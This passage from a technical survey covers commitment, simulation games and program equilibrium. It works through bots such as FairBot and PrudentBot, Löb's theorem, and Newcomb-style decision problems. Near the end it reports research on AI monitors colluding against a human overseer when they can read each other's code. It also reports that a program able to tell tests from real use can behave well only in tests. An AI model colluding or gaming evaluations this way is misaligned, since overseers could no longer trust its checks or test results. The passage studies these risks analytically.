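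The theorem also requires the leader to choose the strategy it commits to. A fixed-code agent is like a leader whose strategy someone else chose, perhaps without considering who might read it. The theorem does not protect such an agent, and a badly chosen visible strategy can leave it much worse off.

Los Angeles International Airport used such a commitment in its security. Letchford and colleagues describe its ARMOR system, which randomly placed checkpoints on the approach roads and helped choose routes for dog patrols. Someone who watched the airport for months could have learned the odds of meeting a checkpoint on each road, but not where the next one would be. The airport's planners could set the odds with such an observer in mind.

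### Paying to simulate the other player

In the leadership model, the follower sees the commitment without effort. In practice, reading or testing a program takes effort, and a counterpart may decide not to bother. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player, the simulator, can give up an amount c of its payoff to learn exactly what the other is about to do. The simulator then makes its best response, so if the other player is about to take action b, simulating gives the simulator its highest possible payoff against b, minus c. The simulated player either doesn't know whether it has been simulated or can't react to it.

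The main example is a game of trust. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage them. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000, which includes all of Alice's savings. If Alice walks out, neither gains anything. When she can't simulate the assistant, she expects it to defect, so she walks out.

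Now suppose Bobble shares enough of the assistant's code for Alice to simulate it for $7,000. She can't simulate every time, because Bobble would then always cooperate and she would save money by trusting it blindly. If she always did that, Bobble would defect. In the equilibrium with simulation, Alice therefore randomises between simulating and trusting blindly, and Bobble between cooperating and defecting, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent.

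Suppose Alice simulates with probability q and otherwise trusts blindly. Bobble gets $25,000 from cooperating and an average of $150,000 × (1 − q) from defecting, and these are equal when q is 5/6. Simulating costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 whenever Bobble would have defected, so it breaks even when Bobble defects with probability 0.07. At these probabilities, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, and both do better than if she had walked out.

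As simulation gets cheaper, Bobble defects less, but Alice still simulates 5/6 of the time because her rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Her average gain is 25 − 1.25c, where c is the cost of simulation and both are in thousands of dollars, so she gains nothing if simulation costs $20,000. The old outcome also remains an equilibrium at any positive cost, because if Alice is sure that Bobble will defect, she has no reason to pay to confirm it.

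Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for any game where letting the simulated player commit to an action first would leave both players better off than in every ordinary equilibrium. If a technical condition rules out certain ties, and simulation reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, then simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. Only a lack of trust prevents cooperation in these games, and a player that nobody can simulate misses out on this gain.

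In zero-sum games, by contrast, simulation never helps the simulated player and often hurts it. Suppose one player picks a number from 1 to 10 and the other tries to guess it, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Without simulation, the picker wins nine times out of ten and averages 0.8. If the guesser can learn the number by simulation for less than 1.8, it will always do so, and the picker will lose 1 every time. Picking at random doesn't help, because in the 2023 model the simulator also learns the result of any randomization.

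Simulation can also hurt the simulator, as Stackelberg's second firm illustrates. In one of the paper's examples, the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1 when neither can see the other's choice. Making simulation free and optional creates another equilibrium, in which the other player switches to a different action because it knows how the simulator will respond. The simulator then gets 1 and the other player gets 2.

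Both players can lose when cooperation depends on a secret that one of them can predict. Suppose two people can start a business that would bring each of them 100. One of them keeps her share in an account with a four-letter password, and the other can try to steal it. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess would send him to jail, so he won't try, and the business goes ahead. If he could easily simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money, getting 200 and leaving her with −10. She would expect this and refuse to start the business, so each would get 0 instead of 100, even though she would have been a good partner.

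Some games have a different equilibrium favouring each player. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If somebody pays one driver to simulate the other, so that it always does, the simulated driver can decide to go straight, knowing that the simulator will see this and swerve. Only the equilibrium that favours the simulated driver then survives. But if the simulated driver's fixed code always swerves, the simulator will see that it can safely go straight.

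These results assume that the simulator always plays its best response, so they exclude threats it wouldn't want to carry out. A player that gains from being simulated in this model could still lose to a counterpart that used the same knowledge for extortion. The model also assumes that simulation is always accurate and that the program Alice examines is the one she later deals with.

### When the counterpart sees the odds but not the coin

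The 2024 paper changes one of these assumptions by letting the simulator learn the other player's probabilities but not predict how the coin will land. This unpredictability protects the agent in matching pennies. It would also protect the business with the password, since a simulation would reveal only that the owner chooses her password at random. In a game of trust, however, it can eliminate the gains from simulation.

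Kovařík and colleagues show why with slightly different payoffs. Alice and Bob each gain 20 if she trusts his robot and it cooperates. If it defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, and Alice would still trust it after a simulation, because she would expect to gain 18.8. The same reasoning leads him to lower the rate to about 83 per cent, where she expects to gain almost nothing by trusting the robot. But then she can't recover the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate. Bob then does best to send a robot that always defects, so she walks out.

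Cooperation can return if Alice has a safer way to trust Bob. Suppose she can also trust him partially, so that each of them gains 10 if the robot cooperates but she loses only 25 if it defects. The robot can't tell partial trust from full trust. If it cooperates less than about 88 per cent of the time, Alice will switch from full to partial trust, which is worse for Bob, so he has a reason not to lower the rate further. At that rate, full trust is worth about 5.9 to her, so she still gains if simulating the robot takes 2 from her payoff. In equilibrium, Bob still occasionally sends a robot that always defects, but he does so less often as simulating takes less from her payoff.

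More generally, the 2024 paper proves that this kind of simulation can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. The simulated player can then reduce the simulator's gain from trusting it until simulating is no longer worthwhile. Simulation can still help when the players must coordinate as well as trust each other. Deciding whether it helps in a given game is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

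### Being seen and having no choice of what is seen

In all these simulation games, the simulated player chooses its strategy knowing that it may be simulated. Bobble can instruct its assistant to cooperate, but an assistant with fixed code has to use the instructions it already has. Comparing three payoffs helps show where such an agent's loss comes from: what it gets when the counterpart can't check its disposition, what it gets when the counterpart can, and what it could get by showing the best possible disposition.

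| Game and fixed disposition | Unseen | Seen | Best it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row and column game, always plays Up | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| HeatingUp, runs hot, Omega distrustful | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Matching pennies, fixed sequence | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| HeatingUp, runs hot, Omega trusting | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Business with a password the partner can learn | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The table assumes that the counterpart in matching pennies never sees the coin and guesses at random if it can't read the program. "Trusting" and "distrustful" describe what Omega would do without a thermometer.

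In the row and column game, and with a distrustful Omega, the agent loses nothing by being seen. It only misses a gain, because it cannot choose what the counterpart sees. In matching pennies, the agent loses 1 by being seen. A program with a hidden coin would avoid this loss, so the agent loses only because its code is both visible and badly suited to being visible.

Visibility itself harms an agent when even the best disposition it could show would do worse than the agent did unseen. With a trusting Omega, AIXItl loses 2 because of the thermometer, and a better choice of program would recover only 1. The password's owner can recover nothing, because any password she chooses will also be visible.

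An unseen agent's payoff depends on what the counterpart believes about agents of its kind. Suppose every assistant on the market has fixed code, and some always cooperate while the rest always defect. Alice knows the proportions but can't tell which kind she has been offered. With the payoffs from the 2023 trust game and a simulation cost of $7,000, her best choices are as follows.

| Share that cooperate | If Alice can't simulate | If Alice can simulate |
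|---|---|---|
| Below 28% | Walks out | Walks out |
| 28% to 80% | Walks out | Simulates |
| 80% to 93% | Trusts blindly | Simulates |
| Above 93% | Trusts blindly | Trusts blindly |

When cooperators make up between 28 and 80 per cent of the market, simulation brings each cooperative assistant $25,000 that it couldn't otherwise have earned. Defectors get nothing with or without simulation, so they only miss out on a gain. Between 80 and 93 per cent, Alice would have trusted the cooperators anyway, and simulation costs each defector the $150,000 it would have taken from her. Above 93 per cent, defectors are so rare that Alice doesn't simulate, and they keep the $150,000. If simulation cost only $1,000, she would keep simulating until cooperators made up 99 per cent of the market.

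## Verification by reading source code

In the simulation games, only one player could examine the other. When two programs can read each other's source code, each can base its behaviour on what it reads, and programs that would otherwise defect can sometimes cooperate.

### The program game

Suppose that each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other's text as its input and outputs either "cooperate" or "defect", and the players get the usual payoffs. Write run(p, q) for the action that program p outputs after reading q, and u for the payoff table. A player who submits p against q gets

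U(p, q) = u(run(p, q), run(q, p)).

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could get more by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches to defection leaves the other's action unchanged. In the program version, a change to p can change both terms of the formula, so a player who submits a less cooperative program may lose the other's cooperation.

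*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes versions of the idea from the 1980s. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates with a copy of itself and never cooperates with a program that defects against it. In 1987, Ken Binmore suggested that players modelled as computers could begin a game by exchanging numbers that encode their programs, though he still thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.

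When the agent's code is fixed, so is its submission, and the counterpart can look for the best response to it. If the agent's program always cooperates, the best response is a program that defects, and the agent gets 0. To get 2, the agent needs code that makes cooperation the counterpart's best response.

### Comparing text

The program that McAfee and Howard described now goes by the name CliqueBot. It compares the opponent's text with its own.

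```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's text is identical to CliqueBot's text:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

CliqueBot can refer to its own text by quining, a standard technique that lets a program reproduce its own code. Two CliqueBots get 2 each, and a player who submits any other program against CliqueBot faces defection and gets at most 1, so the two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, which in this literature means it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

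But CliqueBot is brittle. If one player adds a comment to the code, the program works as before, but the texts differ and both programs defect. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* points out that the original versions would have defected against each other, since Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a mathematical formula. A designer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable texts, but would then have to anticipate every program worth cooperating with. Omega's register check in the Precommitment game rejects trustworthy machines for the same reason.

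Text comparison can also enforce an unequal deal. Suppose program A always cooperates with program B, B cooperates with A 60 per cent of the time, and each defects against any other text. A's owner then receives an average payoff of 1.2 and B's owner receives 2.4. Either would get at most 1 by submitting a different program, so this is also a program equilibrium. A player whose counterpart has already submitted B can do no better than submit A.

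### Running the other program

A program could ignore how its opponent is written and run it to see what it does. The simplest version copies the result.

```
MirrorBot(opponent):
    run opponent on MirrorBot's text
    output the same action
```

This works against a program that always cooperates or always defects. But when two MirrorBots meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever. A time limit doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each program gives up after a million steps and defects. The simulated program also needs a million steps before it gives up, so the program running it reaches its own limit first, and both defect. If they cooperated after giving up instead, an opponent could exploit them by wasting a million steps and then defecting.

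Another way to stop the regress is to simulate the opponent against a simpler program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) includes a program that does this, TitForTatBot, which checks how its opponent would treat an unconditional cooperator and treats the opponent the same way. Another program in the paper, OBot, exploits TitForTatBot by treating unconditional cooperators well and TitForTatBot badly.

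Caspar Oesterheld's εGroundedFairBot (2019) keeps the direct simulation but gives it a random way to stop. The symbol ε stands for a small probability.

```
εGroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run opponent on εGroundedFairBot's text
        output the same action
```

When two copies meet, they start a chain of simulations, and each program in the chain has a chance ε of ending it. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, after 1/ε programs on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last program cooperates, the program that ran it does the same, and so on back to the start, so the two copies always cooperate.

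If the opponent cooperates with probability p, εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and with the usual payoffs the opponent gets 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p on average. As long as ε is below one half, this is highest when p is 1, so the opponent's best response is to cooperate. But εGroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates with a defector. With ε at 0.05, it averages 0.95 against a program that always defects, slightly less than the security level of 1.

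### Searching for a proof

A program can also analyze its opponent's code without running it. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues based on an unpublished result by Vladimir Slepnev, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it.

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent cooperates with FairBot:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs, so a statement about a program's output can be written as a statement about numbers. FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, so it is unexploitable as long as these axioms prove only true statements.

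This FairBot searches through infinitely many possible proofs, so no computer could run it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which considers only proofs of up to k characters.

```
DupocBot(k)(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows
       that opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k):
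        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

When two of these programs meet, they cooperate if k is large enough. Each will cooperate only if it can first prove that the other will, which depends on the other finding the same kind of proof. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do. After about five minutes of discussion, some 95 per cent guessed that the proof searches would fail and the programs would defect.

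### How Löb's theorem produces cooperation

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If the axioms prove "if □P, then P", where □P means that P has a proof, then they also prove P. The axioms can therefore prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only for statements that they can prove anyway. This is surprising because we would expect sensible axioms to prove it for every P.

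Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument is as follows.

1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the first does, so if □A, then B.
2. The first FairBot follows the same rule, so if □B, then A.
3. A proof of "A and B" would supply a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. By the first two steps, both programs would then cooperate. So if □(A and B), then A and B.
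5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".

Both programs search for the proof in the last step, so each finds it and cooperates. Neither has to simulate the other, and there is no infinite regress.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. Let S be the sentence "if □S, then P", where □S means that S has a proof. Logicians can construct such a sentence in arithmetic by a method similar to quining. Suppose that S has a proof. The axioms then prove "if □S, then P". They also prove □S, because any proof that exists can be checked within arithmetic. They therefore prove P. So if □S, then □P. The theorem assumes that if □P, then P, so it follows that if □S, then P. This is S itself, so the argument is a proof of S. Since S has a proof, P follows.

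The same reasoning does not prove that both FairBots defect, because a FairBot that found a proof of defection would not act on it. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") does act on such a proof. It is DupocBot with the two actions swapped, so it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. CupodBot looks like the friendlier program, but Löb's theorem implies that two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large. Each finds a proof that the other will defect, and the conclusion is true only because both act on such proofs.

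FairBots written in different programming languages can still cooperate, because the argument uses only what the programs do. A FairBot in BASIC and a FairBot written as a formula would each get 2, whereas the corresponding CliqueBots would each get 1. Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar might work for two companies that each have a policy of cooperating once they know the other will. After inspecting each other's rules, the companies could sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate, and that prediction would be enough to make them do so. But the theorem applies to formal proofs, and Critch and colleagues leave open whether there is a more direct proof that matches this informal argument.

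### Exploiting a program that always cooperates

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could defect and get 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit CooperateBot. PrudentBot also checks how its opponent would treat DefectBot, a program that always defects.

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
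       and a proof that opponent defects against DefectBot:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

CooperateBot passes the first check but fails the second, because it would cooperate even with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 3, and CooperateBot gets 0. FairBot passes both checks. It defects against DefectBot because it can find no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, and the argument from Löb's theorem shows that it cooperates with PrudentBot. The same argument shows that PrudentBot cooperates with itself.

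PrudentBot makes the second check using Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that says Peano arithmetic is consistent. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot has to rule out an inconsistency. Peano arithmetic alone is not enough for this, because Kurt Gödel showed that it cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

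The table shows what the program in each row gets against the program in each column, if the proof searches have no length limit.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot could not cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot by looking only at how each treats PrudentBot, because both provably cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues prove that no program of this logical type can treat the two differently in this way unless it also examines how its opponent treats some third program. PrudentBot can identify CooperateBot's weakness only by checking how it would respond to a defector, even if CooperateBot may never meet one.

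If a counterpart would have cooperated without reading CooperateBot's code, but reads it and defects, CooperateBot loses 2, which is an extracted loss. If the counterpart would have defected anyway, as in the standard analysis, CooperateBot gets 0 whether or not the counterpart reads its code. The harm to CooperateBot is then a forgone gain of 2, because it would have got 2 against PrudentBot if it had run FairBot's code.

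Barasz and colleagues answer the objection that PrudentBot treats CooperateBot unfairly by comparing CooperateBot to a cold virus. The virus could mutate into something much worse but almost certainly won't, so it is technically "cooperating" with the patient. Yet nobody thinks the patient should return the favor by infecting friends. The example shows that unconditional cooperation doesn't by itself oblige others to reciprocate, but it does little to settle what is owed to a cooperator whose welfare matters.

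### What fixed code can secure

FairBot and PrudentBot run fixed code that makes their action depend on what they can verify about the opponent, so they don't need to modify themselves. A counterpart can learn from FairBot's code that it will get a payoff of 2 if it provably cooperates and 1 if it defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fixed program can therefore be fully visible to its opponent and still never get less than its security level.

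It helps that these programs respond only to one another's behaviour. Barasz and colleagues prove that such programs treat two opponents alike if the opponents provably behave alike.

An unexploitable program can still miss out on gains. For any program X, someone can write a program that cooperates with everything except X, so no program can do best against every opponent. TrollBot, a less arbitrary example, cooperates with an opponent only if it can prove that the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets a payoff of 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot gets 1. Barasz and colleagues doubt that such programs would arise naturally but have no formal argument for excluding them.

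### Limits of code inspection

No general procedure can work out what every program will do. Suppose a checker always correctly predicted whether one program would cooperate with another. Someone could then write a program that ran the checker on itself and did the opposite of what the checker predicted. The prediction would be wrong, so no such checker can exist. A verifier can still understand many particular programs, but it needs a rule for the ones it can't understand, such as FairBot's rule of defecting against them.

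A limit on proof length creates further gaps in what can be proved, because proving that a search will fail can take a longer proof than the search allows. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect against a copy of itself, and cooperates if it finds one. Finding such a proof would make AntiBot cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If the axioms prove only true statements, no such proof exists and AntiBot defects. Any formal proof that it defects must therefore be longer than k symbols.

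A program's default action when its proof search runs out determines which kind of harm it risks. A CupodBot limited to ten characters can't write down a proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. Critch and colleagues estimate that a limit of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, would be more than enough. With a short limit, DupocBot makes the opposite mistake. It defects even against CooperateBot, and two such DupocBots get 1 each instead of 2.

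Longer searches quickly become impractical. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10<sup>170</sup> strings of 100 characters, and a program that goes through them in alphabetical order will not finish in any practical amount of time. Oesterheld argued that simulation needs far less computation. Critch and colleagues reply that the designer can choose the order of the search. If both programs try the right proof first, they will cooperate in a fraction of a second. But the designer must know roughly what that proof looks like in advance, which is harder the more the two programs differ.

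An honest program may also be too complicated to verify. DupocBot cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can prove within its proof-search limit, so a program that is too complicated gets a payoff of 1 even if it would have cooperated reliably. An agent with fixed code can't rewrite itself more clearly, so its forgone gain is 1, the same as if it were dishonest.

Like the simulation games, all these methods assume that each program reads the same code its opponent will run. LaVictoire and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange of code the most obviously artificial part of their model.

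### Checking the theory by machine

The behavior of programs like these is easy to misjudge. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot and CupodBot would cooperate. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that one will cooperate and the other defect. But the researchers could not prove the conjecture, because swapping the two actions in the programs does not automatically swap them in the axioms the programs use.

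Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by choosing axioms that treat the two actions alike. The axioms specify that one action stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. This means DupocBot's search succeeds if and only if CupodBot's does, so they take opposite actions. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0, whatever limit they share. The proof covers this particular set of axioms, and the outcome might differ with others.

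CupodBot loses to DupocBot even though DupocBot isn't designed to exploit it. DupocBot defects because it finds no proof that CupodBot will cooperate, while CupodBot cooperates because it finds no proof that DupocBot will defect.

Duclaux and colleagues also found an error in the 2022 paper, which claims that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID is meant to guard against exploitation, and it defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. If there were a proof that DIMCID defects, the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" would be true automatically, because its first half would be false. DIMCID could then prove the statement and would defect. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID therefore defects against every opponent, as DefectBot does, if its search limit is large enough.

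To guard against such errors, Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean 4, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. The theory takes up about 159,000 lines and includes 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI models wrote most of the code in about two months, and the human authors directed them. To trust the results, a reader has to check that ten basic definitions mean what they should, but doesn't have to trust the models.

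The 12 programs form 78 pairings, counting each program against itself, and the Lean proofs settle 69 of them. The other nine depend on the open mathematical question of whether the axioms can prove, in about n symbols, that no contradiction can be derived from them in n symbols or fewer. The behaviour of a version of PrudentBot with limited searches depends on the same question, because it has to prove that its opponent's search against DefectBot will fail. It cooperates with DupocBot and with itself if short enough proofs exist, and defects against both otherwise. PrudentBot's advantage over FairBot is therefore established only for the idealised version with unlimited searches.

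### When programs know only part of the code

Real counterparts rarely have an agent's full code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it is facing. A caution level, α, determines how sure a program must be before it cooperates. Suppose DupocBot thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it faces a copy of itself and a 30 per cent chance that it faces DefectBot. It cooperates if α is 0.6 and defects if α is 0.8. This version of DupocBot can be exploited, because it may cooperate with an opponent that turns out to be DefectBot.

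Partial information about a program doesn't always help. Suppose that each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action the player chooses. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the equilibrium outcomes in which each player submits a single program are then the same as the equilibria of the original game in which neither player randomises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Their example is testing a program on a set of inputs. If the program can distinguish the tests from real use, it can behave well in the tests and badly afterwards.

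Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator loses 1. The players could choose from eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The researchers worked out the equilibria and simulated populations in which a program became more common whenever its payoff was above average.

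With full access to the code, the equilibria fell into three groups, in which the probability of mutual cooperation was 1, 0 and 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player used DupocBot at least one ninth of the time. All 1,000 simulated populations started from random mixtures and ended in full cooperation. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs designed to single out DupocBot and CupodBot, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation.

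For partial access, they measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removes. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits, so information that leaves 1.5 bits has a transparency of 0.5. They blurred the information in two ways, one that made programs harder to tell apart if they behaved alike and one that did so if their code had a similar structure. They varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

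| Caution level α | Blurred by behaviour | Blurred by code structure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium. Below them, the populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency, where they kept cycling and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

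The numbers depend heavily on the setup. The bottom row follows almost directly from the rules, because blurred information always leaves some chance that the opponent is DefectBot, and a DupocBot with α at 1 cooperates only if there is no such chance. The sharp thresholds also depend on the assumption that the proofs in the unsettled pairings are too long to find. If they aren't, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears at some low transparency levels and not others. The experiments use only eight very small programs, so they can show that more transparency may increase cooperation, but not how much transparency a real agent would need.

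Duclaux and colleagues don't assume that this cooperation is desirable. They are interested in AI systems that check one another's work for a human overseer. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both prefer that neither reports, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating means colluding against the overseer. Letting the systems read each other's code could then make the checks less reliable. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers should control how much such systems can learn about one another, but acknowledge a large gap between their toy programs and neural networks.

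## Agents whose choices can be predicted

A counterpart that can't read an agent's code may still predict its choices from its past behaviour, its tone of voice or the record of similar agents. The predictions don't have to be very accurate. In one game, a seller whose predictions are right 51 per cent of the time can make a steady profit from an agent that reasons carefully about what each of its choices will cause.

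### Causal decision theory

Causal decision theory holds that a rational agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives several formulas for this, including one by the philosopher David Lewis:

EU(A) = P(K₁)·U(A, K₁) + P(K₂)·U(A, K₂) + …

Each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on its acts. P(K) is the probability of that hypothesis, which is the same for every act, and U(A, K) is the value of doing A if the hypothesis is true. Evidential decision theory, the main rival, instead uses the probability of each state of the world given that the agent does A. An act can then score well because it is evidence of a good outcome, even if it does nothing to cause that outcome.

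The theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), box A visibly contains $1,000 and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. She put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

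Let p be the probability that box B is full. A causal agent expects $1,000,000p from taking box B alone and $1,000,000p + $1,000 from taking both, so it takes both whatever p is. An evidential agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking two, so it takes one. Agents who take both boxes usually leave with only $1,000, even though both lines of reasoning seemed valid to Nozick, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts.

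The agent's disposition affects both its choice and the prediction. A causal agent can accept this, but it treats the prediction as fixed and compares only the effects of the acts still available. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) attributes the problem to the agent's causal map, which leaves out its own decision function. Like an agent with fixed code, a causal agent treats the signal its counterpart sees as fixed, even if it could have changed its code before the counterpart looked.

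How the predictor works may also matter. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends taking both boxes if the predictor sorts people into categories and relies on how past participants behaved. If she runs a simulation detailed enough to be conscious, the one choosing may be the simulation, which the paper argues should take one box. Suppose a causal agent cares about the real agent's winnings and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is the simulation. Taking one box then has an expected benefit of $10,000, because the simulation's choice fills the box, and an expected cost of $990.

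The distinction between predicting from a category and predicting by simulation is less clear for software. A predictor who has watched a thousand copies of a program relies on a category, but every member of that category runs the same code.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In the Parfit's hitchhiker problem, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take it to the city if it will withdraw $1,000 there and pay her. She can't enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares treat being left to die as a loss of $1,000,000.

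Once the agent reaches the city, it is safe whether it pays or not. Paying would gain it nothing and cost it $1,000, so a causal agent keeps the money. The agent can work this out while still in the desert. If it promises to pay, it is lying, and the driver will almost certainly notice. It can't avoid this by sincerely deciding to pay, because it can't decide to do something it knows it won't do.

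Suppose dying is worth $0 and the driver judges payers and non-payers equally well. She rescues 99 per cent of the agents that would pay, so they average 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010. She rescues only 1 per cent of those that wouldn't, so they average $10,000. The causal agent, which wouldn't pay, therefore has a forgone gain of $979,010. The driver's skill at detecting lies doesn't harm the agent if, without it, she would never give anyone a ride, because the agent would then get $0. But if she would believe every promise without it, her skill costs the agent $990,000, which is an extracted loss.

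The wiki entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces could create the same problem. With these payoffs, a disposition to pay is worth having even if the driver is right just 50.1 per cent of the time, because a small improvement in the chance of survival is worth more than $1,000.

An evidential agent also dies in the desert. If it reached the city, it would refuse to pay, because its rescue would already be certain and paying would only be evidence that it was $1,000 poorer. The driver predicts this and leaves it behind. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an evidential agent would take both boxes if it saw the million, so the predictor leaves box B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the agent would pay for a blindfold, because it takes one box only if it can't see what is inside.

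People who feel bound by their promises don't have this difficulty, as long as the driver can tell that they feel bound. An agent whose fixed code makes it choose each act for its effects can't learn to feel bound by its promises, even if it knows exactly how valuable that would be.

### The Adversarial Offer

The hitchhiker misses a benefit, but prediction can also leave a causal agent worse off than if it had refused to play. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces a game called the Adversarial Offer, in which a seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer can buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. The buyer knows all this and cannot randomise in a way that the seller is unable to predict.

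Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25 per cent chance of containing $3. The box is therefore worth an average of $0.75 but costs $1, so the buyer loses $0.25 on average.

Suppose a causal agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the seller predicted it would buy box 1, a 30 per cent chance that she predicted box 2 and a 10 per cent chance that she predicted neither. It then gives box 1 a 40 per cent chance of containing money and box 2 a 70 per cent chance. The expected profits are $0.20 for box 1 and $1.10 for box 2. The agent can't change yesterday's prediction, so it buys box 2.

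Other beliefs lead to the same kind of mistake. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the probabilities that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. The agent therefore always expects a profit of at least ½ × $3 − $1, or $0.50, from its better box. Once it has paid, it can update on its own choice and see that the box is probably empty.

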